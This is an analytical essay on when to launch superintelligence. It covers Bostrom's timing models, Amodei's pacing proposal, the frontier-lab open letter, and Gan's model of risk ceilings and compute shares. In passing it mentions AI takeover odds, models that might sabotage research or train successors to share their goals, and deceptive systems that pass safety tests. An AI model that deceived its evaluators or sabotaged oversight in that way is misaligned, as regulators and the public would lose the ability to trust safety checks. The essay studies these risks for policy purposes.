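
If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The table uses two values of m. One is an assumed extinction rate of 0.001 a year for humanity as a whole. The other, 0.025, is the yearly chance of death for someone with an average of 40 years left. Using it changes the question to how likely a typical person is to live to see superintelligence succeed.

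| m | r | Launch risk at which to stop waiting | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% | 170 years | 77% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5% | 23 years | 97% |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 71% | None | 50% |
| 0.025 | 0.1 | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 0.025 | 0.2 | 11% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 0.025 | 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 90% |

With m = 0.025, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, waiting achieves too little, and when it is fast, the safety work is soon done. The wait is longest, at a little over nine years, when r is about 0.08. At m = 0.001, by contrast, lowering r from 0.2 to 0.01 lengthens the wait from 23 years to 170. Two people who agree that safety research is going slowly could therefore disagree about whether that is a reason to launch sooner or later, if one is thinking of people alive today and the other of humanity's survival.

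### How a safety technique can raise total risk

Developers and governments may also use a higher m than humanity should. A government that fears nuclear war, for example, is more likely to be destroyed than humanity is to go extinct. If r is 0.1, humanity with m = 0.001 should wait until the launch risk falls to 1 percent, while a government with m = 0.01 would launch at 9 percent. In the forum model, spreading a safety technique could therefore increase the danger if it lowers the launch risk below a developer's or government's threshold but not below humanity's.

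Suppose a careful developer uses humanity's threshold, has a launch risk of 2 percent, and needs seven more years to reduce it to 1 percent. A selfish developer with m = 0.01 has a launch risk of 30 percent and needs 12 years to reduce it to 9 percent. If they share nothing, the careful developer launches first, and the total chance of catastrophe, including seven years of background risk, is under 2 percent. If the careful developer publishes a technique that cuts the selfish developer's risk to 8 percent, the selfish developer launches at once and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

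Without the careful developer, the same publication would have helped, because the selfish developer would have launched at 9 percent in 12 years and now launches at 8 percent. The model therefore supports secrecy only when someone more careful would otherwise launch first, or when something else would have kept the selfish developer from launching.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies a similar rule from a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom starts from the comparison between launching now and never launching, where the break-even risk was 97 percent, and then adds the option of waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 0.025) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.0007). If the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at rate r, a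 launch at time t gives an expected

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ exp(−rt))/m₁

further years of life. The first term is life before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the launch should take place once the risk is down to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

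P* stays at 97 percent only if r is zero, meaning that waiting makes the launch no safer. The next table gives the threshold for several rates of safety progress, along with some of Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Threshold P* | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
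| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year, the Bostrom table has 14.3 years, the same as for 80 percent, but his formula gives 31.4.)

If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk drops from 97 to 19 percent. Quoting the 97 percent as Bostrom's view of tolerable risk therefore leaves out the more important half of his argument. He presents the paper partly as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI and regard disaster as almost certain. At a 99 percent risk, his model also rules out launching if safety never improves, but if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 16 years.

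The table assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population. At his constant rate, 22 percent of people alive today would die within ten years, compared with about 8 percent at the current rate. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, using 0.8 percent for m₀ in the threshold formula lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the right answer probably lies between the two.

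The best launch date also varies greatly between people. With the same 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, someone who can expect to live ten more years should want a launch in about four months, while someone who can expect 60 more should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for society moves earlier.

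### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

If people value years of life less the further away they are, discounting them at a rate ρ, the threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). A rate of 3 percent makes distant centuries nearly worthless and lowers the go/no-go threshold from 97 to 44 percent. For a 50 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, launching now is best again.

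Even an infinitely good future would not justify every gamble. With no discounting, it shortens the 9.4-year wait by about three months. Once the future is good enough, the decision depends on the chance of living to see it, and waiting raises that chance as long as safety improves faster than people die. In this limit, Bostrom's threshold becomes m₀/(m₀ + r), the same as in the forum model.

People may also value their first extra century more than their tenth. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function, x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where x is discounted, quality-adjusted years of life and γ, set at 0.26, measures risk aversion. With a 3 percent discount rate and a doubled quality of life, the wait in the same example is 8.4 years, and the launch would still have a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.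 If research halved the risk every year, the wait would be 3.6 years and the launch risk 4 percent.

### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Bostrom's more detailed model splits the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, AGI does not yet exist and safety researchers can only work with weaker systems. In Phase 2, AGI exists but its developers haven't deployed it widely. Researchers can now test the real system and use it in their research, so he expects a burst of progress that slows as they run out of easy problems. The table shows his illustrative rates, applied to a risk that starts at 50 percent.

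| Stage of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| b | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| c | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| d | Unlimited | 2% | – |

If AGI is available now, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the end of stage b. Waiting is better than launching while the risk is above a threshold, which depends on the current rate of safety progress. Leaving out risk aversion, the threshold is about 12 percent during stage b and jumps to about 37 percent in stage c, when progress slows. A risk of 26 percent is therefore too high to launch during stage b but acceptable in stage c. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best pause lasts 6.3 years, until the end of stage c.

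Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up Phase 1 as well. Suppose AGI would normally be ten years away and research would lower the risk by 5 percent a year until then. If the risk is 50 percent today, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

If Phase 1 took its normal ten years instead of being hurried, the launch risk after the same pause would be 16 percent, not 26. In Bostrom's model, hurrying is worth the extra ten points because about a fifth of people alive today would otherwise die during those ten years. But for humanity as a whole, hurrying would be a serious mistake, because a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to only about 1 percent over the decade.

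The advice also assumes that the burst in Phase 2 would be just as large if researchers had skipped Phase 1. Someone who agrees with Soares that alignment needs decades of serial theoretical work would expect a smaller burst, since researchers who study the real system without a good theory may not know what to look for. If the productivity of stages a and b depends on the theory from Phase 1, hurrying through Phase 1 removes much of the reason to pause later.

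A further version adds safety tests. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and the system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. In a simpler example, a system's risk is either 5 or 80 percent, with equal odds, for an average of 42.5 percent. If it passes a test, the chance that its risk is 5 percent rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83 percent, and the average risk falls to 18 percent. If it fails, the average risk rises to 76 percent. The decision-maker can then launch sooner after a pass and later after a failure, instead of on a date fixed in advance.

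In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent, but the result is still better on his measure. Bostrom points out that the benefit requires decision-makers to act on bad results. It also requires dangerous systems to fail tests more often than safe ones, and leogao worries that skilfully deceptive systems might not.

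### Objections to the timing models

The most important omission is future generations, and Bostrom says that the analysis he planned from their point of view may never get done. His own earlier work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. The forum model gives a rough idea of the difference. For a 50 percent launch risk and r = 0.1, changing m from 0.025 to 0.001 lengthens the wait from 9 years to 39. (Economists have studied a related trade-off between growth and existential risk.)

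A second weakness is that the models take the rate of safety progress as given, although nobody has measured it. They also make the risk fall smoothly over time, whatever people do during the wait. If research could never remove more than half of a 50 percent risk, the nine-year wait at 10 percent progress would shrink to about five, and the risk at launch would be 39 percent. The timing rule can also fail when progress is sudden. Suppose the risk stays at 50 percent for 25 years while researchers finish one of Soares's serial projects, and then drops to zero. The timing rule would favor launching today, because waiting one more year would not lower the risk. Yet waiting the full 25 years would raise humanity's chance of success from 50 to 98 percent, and even a typical living person's chance from 50 to 54 percent. The rule compares each moment only with the next, so anyone who expects a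 late breakthrough has to compare whole plans instead.

The model also assumes a single launch date, which is artificial. Bostrom concedes that developers may deploy superintelligence gradually, but expects the same considerations to apply. They probably do, except that if AI systems too weak to threaten humanity can already cure diseases, part of the benefit no longer depends on the dangerous launch. Halving the death rate to 1.25 percent would lengthen the 9.4-year wait to about 15 years. Bostrom includes a version with lower mortality and agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify much longer delays. But he doubts that near-AGI systems would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. He thinks such systems are more likely to raise death rates at first, for example by spreading the ability to make biological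 weapons, which would favour a shorter pause.

Finally, a pause may go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including a pause so early that it discredits later ones, an exemption that moves development into the military, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. In the forum model, with m = 0.025 and r = 0.1, waiting nine years raises the chance of success from 50 to 64 percent. If there is more than a 21 percent chance that the wait becomes permanent, launching now is better. If the only risk is that the years pass without any safety progress, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is below 57 percent.

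Bostrom thinks a pause by a leading developer is the kind least likely to go wrong, because it ends when a competitor catches up, but this also keeps it short. He estimates current leads at a few months, well below the 1.3 years his model often favours, so longer pauses would need help from governments or competitors. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are similarly unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, largely because governments might regulate badly. If pacing becomes necessary, they would want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. In the timing model, this would raise r, which makes waiting more productive, and lower m, which makes it less harmful.

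### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for a delay without using an explicit model. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. They can learn far more from current models, he writes, and "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more reliable operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. In the model's terms, he believes r was close to zero in 2023 and is now high.

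A two-year delay raises the chance of success if exp(−2m)(1 − P₂) is greater than 1 − P₀, where P₀ is the launch risk without the delay and P₂ is the risk with it. The table shows how far the delay has to lower the risk, which depends on P₀.

| Risk without the delay | Required risk for people alive today (m = 0.025) | Required risk for humanity (m = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 47.4% | Below 49.9% |
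| 20% | Below 15.9% | Below 19.8% |
| 10% | Below 5.4% | Below 9.8% |
| 5% | Below 0.1% | Below 4.8% |

Almost any safety progress justifies a delay if the goal is humanity's survival, but whether the delay benefits people alive today depends on how dangerous the launch would have been. If research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year, as in Bostrom's example for Phase 1, the delay is worthwhile for them only when the risk exceeds about 34 percent. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold falls to 6 percent. These figures assume that the delay postpones all the benefits by two years. Amodei doesn't propose to halt training or technical progress, so the actual loss may be smaller.

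A delay can be worthwhile but still be the wrong length. Suppose that research halves the risk every two years, which seems a fair reading of "greatly reduce". With m = 0.025, the best wait is a little over one year if the risk starts at 10 percent, three years if it starts at 20 percent, and nearly six if it starts at 50 percent. A year or two is about right for someone who puts the risk between 10 and 13 percent. It is too short for anyone who agrees with Christiano, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if people build AI as fast as they can (Christiano and Wiblin).

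The main dispute about Amodei's proposal is whether a short delay can achieve so much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. If two years of careful work could remove only a fifth of a 20 percent risk, the risk would fall to 16 percent. That reduction would narrowly fail the test for people alive today but easily pass the one for humanity. One critic in a forum debate about Anthropic is much more pessimistic than Amodei about current methods but also expects extra years to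 help. That critic put the chance of takeover at around 20 percent if the company had a three-month lead, and substantially lower if it had two or three years and spent them well.

It is also uncertain whether anyone could delay AI development for a chosen length of time. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objects that a speed limit on self-improving AI systems would require a way to measure their speed, which nobody has built. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

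Amodei and Bostrom both want extra time when safety research is most productive, but they disagree about when that is. Bostrom's model puts the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, so slowing down before then mostly wastes time. Amodei thinks current models already offer much of the opportunity for such progress. Christiano wants to slow down early for a separate reason. He argues that developers and governments don't yet have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping will matter most. In Bostrom's model, the decision-maker can start the later pause at will. If people first have to build the ability to pause, hurrying to AGI could leave them unable to carry out the pause that his plan calls for.

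## Rules for pacing by risk ceilings, deadlines and compute shares

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international project that would create, before they are needed, the technology and institutions for deliberately slowing AI development. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported more than 1,100 signatories that day, and the number later passed 1,300.

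*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces the letter in full. The signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They say competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, so they want companies and countries to have the option to slow down together, though not to use it yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary", and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says the signatories call for neither a stop nor a pause.

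OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. By one count that Zvi quotes, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed it, though the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

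People can support preparation whatever they think the risk is, which helped the letter attract signatures but left it vague. Nate Soares complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to models breaking into other companies' systems or to human extinction. The letter doesn't specify how much risk is too much, how long a slowdown should last, or what companies should do with their computing power in the meantime. Eight days later, the AI Futures Project proposed some numbers.

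### Four ways to pace

The AI Futures Project offers four options for the United States. It would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty and use only one of the middle two.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving the best models. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. But they could stockpile training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

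Minimum compute shares would let some capability research continue. In the AI Futures Project's example, at least 70 percent of compute goes to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. Companies could also get around the customer share by having a friendly customer use a model to generate training data and send it back, so the proposal would ban them from buying such data.

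Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the models doing the research would be 10.5 points behind the frontier. If progress were five times as fast, they would be 52.5 points behind. The rule therefore has the largest effect when AI is speeding up research most, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose it. The rule also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

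The AI Futures Project prefers the last option, a limit on risk itself, if governments can carry it out well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations over the next period, and the government would cap that risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could then advance quickly when they had good evidence of safety. They would also have a reason to choose safer methods, even if those methods were ten times less efficient.

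One percent a month is a very high risk by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, or about one in 1.4 million over a month of nonstop flight. The proposed limit is some 14,000 times higher, and the outcome it covers is far worse.

### From 40 percent to 1 percent a month

The 1 percent comes from a chain of judgements that the AI Futures Project gives "for the sake of example." It assumes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that a good system of risk limits would lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project concludes that, with three leading companies, each would incur an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month.

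The post does not show how long the risk is supposed to last, but the hazard formula gives the answer. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Three companies at 1 percent each add about 0.03 a month, so they reach 0.51 after

0.51/0.03 ≈ 17 months.

This is slightly less than the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff, although the risk limits are meant to slow the takeoff down. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could tolerate about a year of delay, which would extend the takeoff to 30 months. At 1 percent per company per month, the total probability of catastrophe over 30 months is 59 percent. Keeping it at 40 percent requires an average of 0.57 percent per company per month. That rounds to "roughly 1 percent", but a full 1 percent adds 19 percentage points to the total.

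Errors by the assessors would matter just as much. If the true hazard were twice their estimate, the chance of surviving the 17 months would fall from 60 percent to 36 percent (0.6²).

### A model of the takeoff period

Li Gan, an economist who also wrote *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns these judgements into a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the takeoff period, during which capability F rises from 0 to 1.

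The first equation describes the growth of compute:

K(t) = K₀ exp(Gt).

Compute doubles every six months, so it grows fourfold in a year and eightfold in 18 months. At full speed, a company gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where x is the share of compute used for capability research and φ(F) is how productive that research is when models of capability F help with it. In the scenario, φ rises tenfold over the takeoff. Together with the square root of eightfold compute, this makes research 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning.

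Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = a × 0.086 × y(s).

Here s is the share of compute used for safety, and y equals 1 at the usual 5 percent. The constant a is the productivity of safety research relative to a fitted value, so a = 1 means the fit is right. Gan assumes that half of all learning at the usual share needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of s:

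y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 √(s/0.05).

Putting all compute into safety therefore increases its share twentyfold but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

The last equation gives the hazard rate:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S).

The state hazard, h, is the danger per month of operating a model of capability F. The step hazard, k, is the danger per unit of capability gained, so its monthly contribution depends on how fast capability is rising. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and each additional 0.69 (ln 2) of S halves them.

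To see what slowing down does, leave out S and add up the hazard over capability levels instead of months. Crossing a small interval dF takes dF/(dF/dt) months, so

H = ∫ h(F)/(dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Speed appears only in the first integral. Suppose a company takes ten months to advance from one capability level to another, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.1. The cumulative hazard is 0.2. At half speed, the state hazard adds up to 0.2 and the step hazard stays at 0.1, so the cumulative hazard rises to 0.3. Slowing down therefore increases the risk unless it also lets researchers cut the hazard by more than a third. To do that, they would need to raise S by about 0.41 before the advance began, which takes nearly five months of research at the fitted rate.

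Slowing down can backfire if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Making researchers use older models raises it by 17 percentage points, because most of the added time comes late, when each month is most dangerous.

An early 12-month pause is an exception because it lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even when researchers learn nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time operating dangerous models. This result assumes that step hazard is no worse when capability rises faster. If a burst of progress after a pause would be especially dangerous, as many people fear, the benefit could disappear or reverse.

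### What a ceiling and a deadline require

A regulator might want to guarantee both that the hazard will never exceed some ceiling and that AI development will not fall too far behind schedule. Gan asks when the regulator can guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research is.

The deadline comes from the competition with China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan therefore requires every capability level to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The risk ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

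Without any safety knowledge, the model at the end of the takeoff would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. Such a system would cause a catastrophe within a month with 94 percent probability. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge must reach

S = ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05.

With all compute going to safety research, S grows by 0.086 × 2.74, or 0.236, a month at the fitted productivity. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least

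4.05/0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. The minimum time is 17.2 months at the fitted research productivity. It rises in inverse proportion as productivity falls, reaching 30 months at 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. A regulator who thinks productivity might be only half the fitted value cannot promise both the ceiling and the deadline. No schedule of pauses changes this, because researchers still have to produce the knowledge and can't do so any faster.

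The required productivity is less sensitive to the risk ceiling than to the deadline. Halving the ceiling means halving the hazard one more time, which takes another 2.9 months of research and raises the required productivity from 0.57 to 0.67. A limit of exactly 1 percent per company would require 0.64. Allowing two years of delay instead of one lowers the requirement to 0.41, which is a strong argument for involving China. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could allow years or even decades of delay, compared with a year or so for the United States alone. It also says a domestic slowdown need not use up the American lead if companies spend the time improving security, because China can currently steal what they develop.

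### Learning first and replaying later

The 17.2-month minimum leaves no compute for developing AI, so meeting it does not prove that a workable plan exists. Gan constructs one called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. Then it follows the original full-speed path a year late.

The second stage takes a smaller share of compute because the total grows. After a year the company has four times as much compute, so it can repeat its original research with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. It can keep using the other 87.5 percent for safety.

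This plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the first year produces 1.96 of S and the next 18 months produce 2.78, totaling 4.74. The plan needs more than 4.05 because capability is still rising quickly at the end, and step hazard then doubles the hazard. Nobody has shown whether any plan works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

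If research is as productive as the fit suggests, the plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the plan's minimum research productivity, it leaves an 8 percent chance. Lower productivity would also make full speed more dangerous. With research half as productive as the fit suggests and the underlying hazards unchanged, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 94 percent.

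Customers bear most of the burden of this safety, since they get nothing for the whole 30 months. Over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services. The percentage looks modest because compute keeps growing, so most of the five-year value comes near the end. That loss is nearly 1.8 times the value they would have received in the first two years. A company with no sales for two and a half years would also need outside funding for its chips, which the model leaves out.

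The plan would sacrifice much less value if the regulator knew more about research productivity. If a regulator could be sure that research is at least as productive as the fitted value, the initial stage could last seven and a half months. Customers would get 39 percent of compute during the replay and lose about 4 percent of the five-year value, but they would still lose half of the two-year value. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

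The main doubt about learning first is whether research on the early models protects against the later ones. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete by the end of the takeoff, the plan needs a productivity of 1.07, which is above the fitted value. Someone who thinks today's alignment methods will mostly fail on superhuman systems should therefore have little confidence in the plan.

### Early and late pauses

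Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive after AGI arrives, and the AI Futures Project also considers late months more valuable because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's scenario, early months are usually more valuable.

The value of pausing for one more month is approximately

mA − w,

where m is how much S researchers gain in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002. A month at the fitted rate therefore removes 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, from the cumulative hazard. By month 15, when capability is halfway to its final level, A has fallen to 1.04 and w has risen to 0.053, so a month removes only 0.036. After month 15.9, pausing at this rate of research makes things worse. For a month at the halfway point to be worth as much as one at the start,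 safety research would have to be nearly twice as productive by then.

The next table compares 12-month pauses in which the company moves its capability compute into safety research. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best date |
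|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses its value, and even then it gains only three points. At least in these four cases, a regulator who isn't sure which row is correct loses little by pausing early. A much larger jump in productivity, like the burst Bostrom imagines, could change this conclusion.

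A ceiling also limits when a pause can start. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling of 0.0492 a month in month 13, so a pause that starts later can't prevent the violation. With the assumptions in the last row, no 12-month pause keeps to this ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.15, a pause would have to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would produce knowledge that fades before it is needed, and a later one would start after the hazard had already passed the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the best start would be at 9.2 months, so a limit meant to protect people can delay a pause past its best date.

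### Fixed shares or a fixed ceiling

A rule that fixes compute shares also fixes when new capabilities arrive, because safety productivity doesn't appear in the equation for capability. If safety research is less productive than expected, risk is higher but the schedule stays the same. Under a risk ceiling, new capabilities arrive later instead. In Gan's scenario, a company that slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling is delayed by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that had promised to stay ahead of China would probably abandon the ceiling long before the delay reached 52 months.

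Gan also compares how much each rule lowers the chance of catastrophe when it causes a year of delay. A negative number means the rule raises the risk. The compute shares in the first column are 25 percent for safety and, in most cases, about 8 percent for capability.

| Assumption about safety research | Compute shares | Pause, compute to safety | Pause, compute to customers | Risk ceiling | Older models for research |
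|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | 8.2 | −20.8 | −6.4 |
| Productivity triples during the takeoff | 63.2 | 55.3 | 13.4 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Half of the knowledge carries over | 47.2 | 41.9 | 9.5 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Progress grows with total safety compute | 70.9 | 67.8 | 16.6 | 73.7 | 36.0 |

(All figures are percentage points, starting from a 75 percent risk at full speed.)

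The ceiling does surprisingly badly in the main scenario, leaving a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe. A company has no reason to change anything until month 13, when it reaches the ceiling. It then stays close to the limit for many months, and a moderate hazard over a long time can add up to more risk than a high hazard over a short time. The ceiling doesn't require the company to choose a better plan such as learn-then-replay, which stays under the same ceiling and leaves a 2 percent risk.

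The ceiling provides only a weak guarantee, because thirty months at 0.0492 a month add up to 1.48, which corresponds to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. A better rule might limit the cumulative hazard. For the AI Futures Project's target of 40 percent, the three companies' combined limit would be 0.51, or 0.17 each. A company would then have a reason to start safety research early, because every later month of danger would count against its limit. But assessors would have to predict a company's risk over the whole takeoff, which is even harder than predicting it for the next month.

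The AI Futures Project anticipated part of this problem in its post, warning that monthly limits might reward low risk now without encouraging long-term alignment research, and that companies would press assessors to declare their models safe. A government could also use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute share that applies to everyone.

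It still favors risk ceilings, arguing that constant compute shares gain most of their extra time at low capability levels, when AI systems are least dangerous and least able to help with safety. In the table, risk ceilings do better only when safety research becomes much more productive as capability rises or as compute grows. In the other rows, compute shares do far better because they start producing knowledge immediately. Evidence on how the productivity of safety research changes between generations of models could settle the disagreement, but nobody has collected it.

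Gan tests a mixed rule that avoids some of the problem. It fixes the shares of compute at 50 percent for safety, 42 percent for customers and 8 percent for capability, and keeps the hazard below a much looser ceiling of 0.5 a month. In all ten versions of the model, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe, delays capability by less than 12 months, and reduces five-year value to customers by about 5 percent.

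### How much depends on the inputs

None of these numbers was measured. The most important is the rate at which safety research lowers hazard, 0.086 a month. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's guess that risk limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. Twelve months at 0.086 a month add 1.03 to S, which lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

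A different guess could reverse the main result. Suppose the forecasters had thought the limits would reduce the risk only to 60 percent. Refitting the model gives a monthly rate of about 0.037. Reaching the same ceiling would then take at least 31 months of pure safety research, but the deadline allows 30, so it would be impossible to keep both promises even if the new fit were exactly right. Many people who agree that AI is dangerous could easily disagree about whether a year of delay would bring the risk to 40 or 60 percent.

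Lowering the initial risk doesn't change the minimum productivity if the ceiling falls in proportion. Gan reruns the model with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the minimum productivity is 0.57 each time. The lower figures are closer to the 5 to 10 percent that surveys of AI researchers have found. When the full-speed risk is 5 percent, the ceiling falls from 0.0492 a month to 0.0018, so companies still have to reduce the hazard 57-fold. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, the minimum productivity would fall to 0.35 for a full-speed risk of 25 percent, 0.21 for 10 percent and 0.11 for 5 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is small can therefore promise a fixed level of safety much more confidently, but can't promise a fixed proportional reduction any more confidently.

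A slower takeoff slightly improves feasibility. If full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, with the same 75 percent risk, the minimum productivity falls to 0.50 and learn-then-replay needs 0.59. But customers lose much more. Under the plan that puts all spare compute into safety, they would get nothing for 48 months and lose 43 percent of five-year value instead of 13 percent. The case for pausing early also applies less widely. If half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a pause moves from month 2 to month 21.

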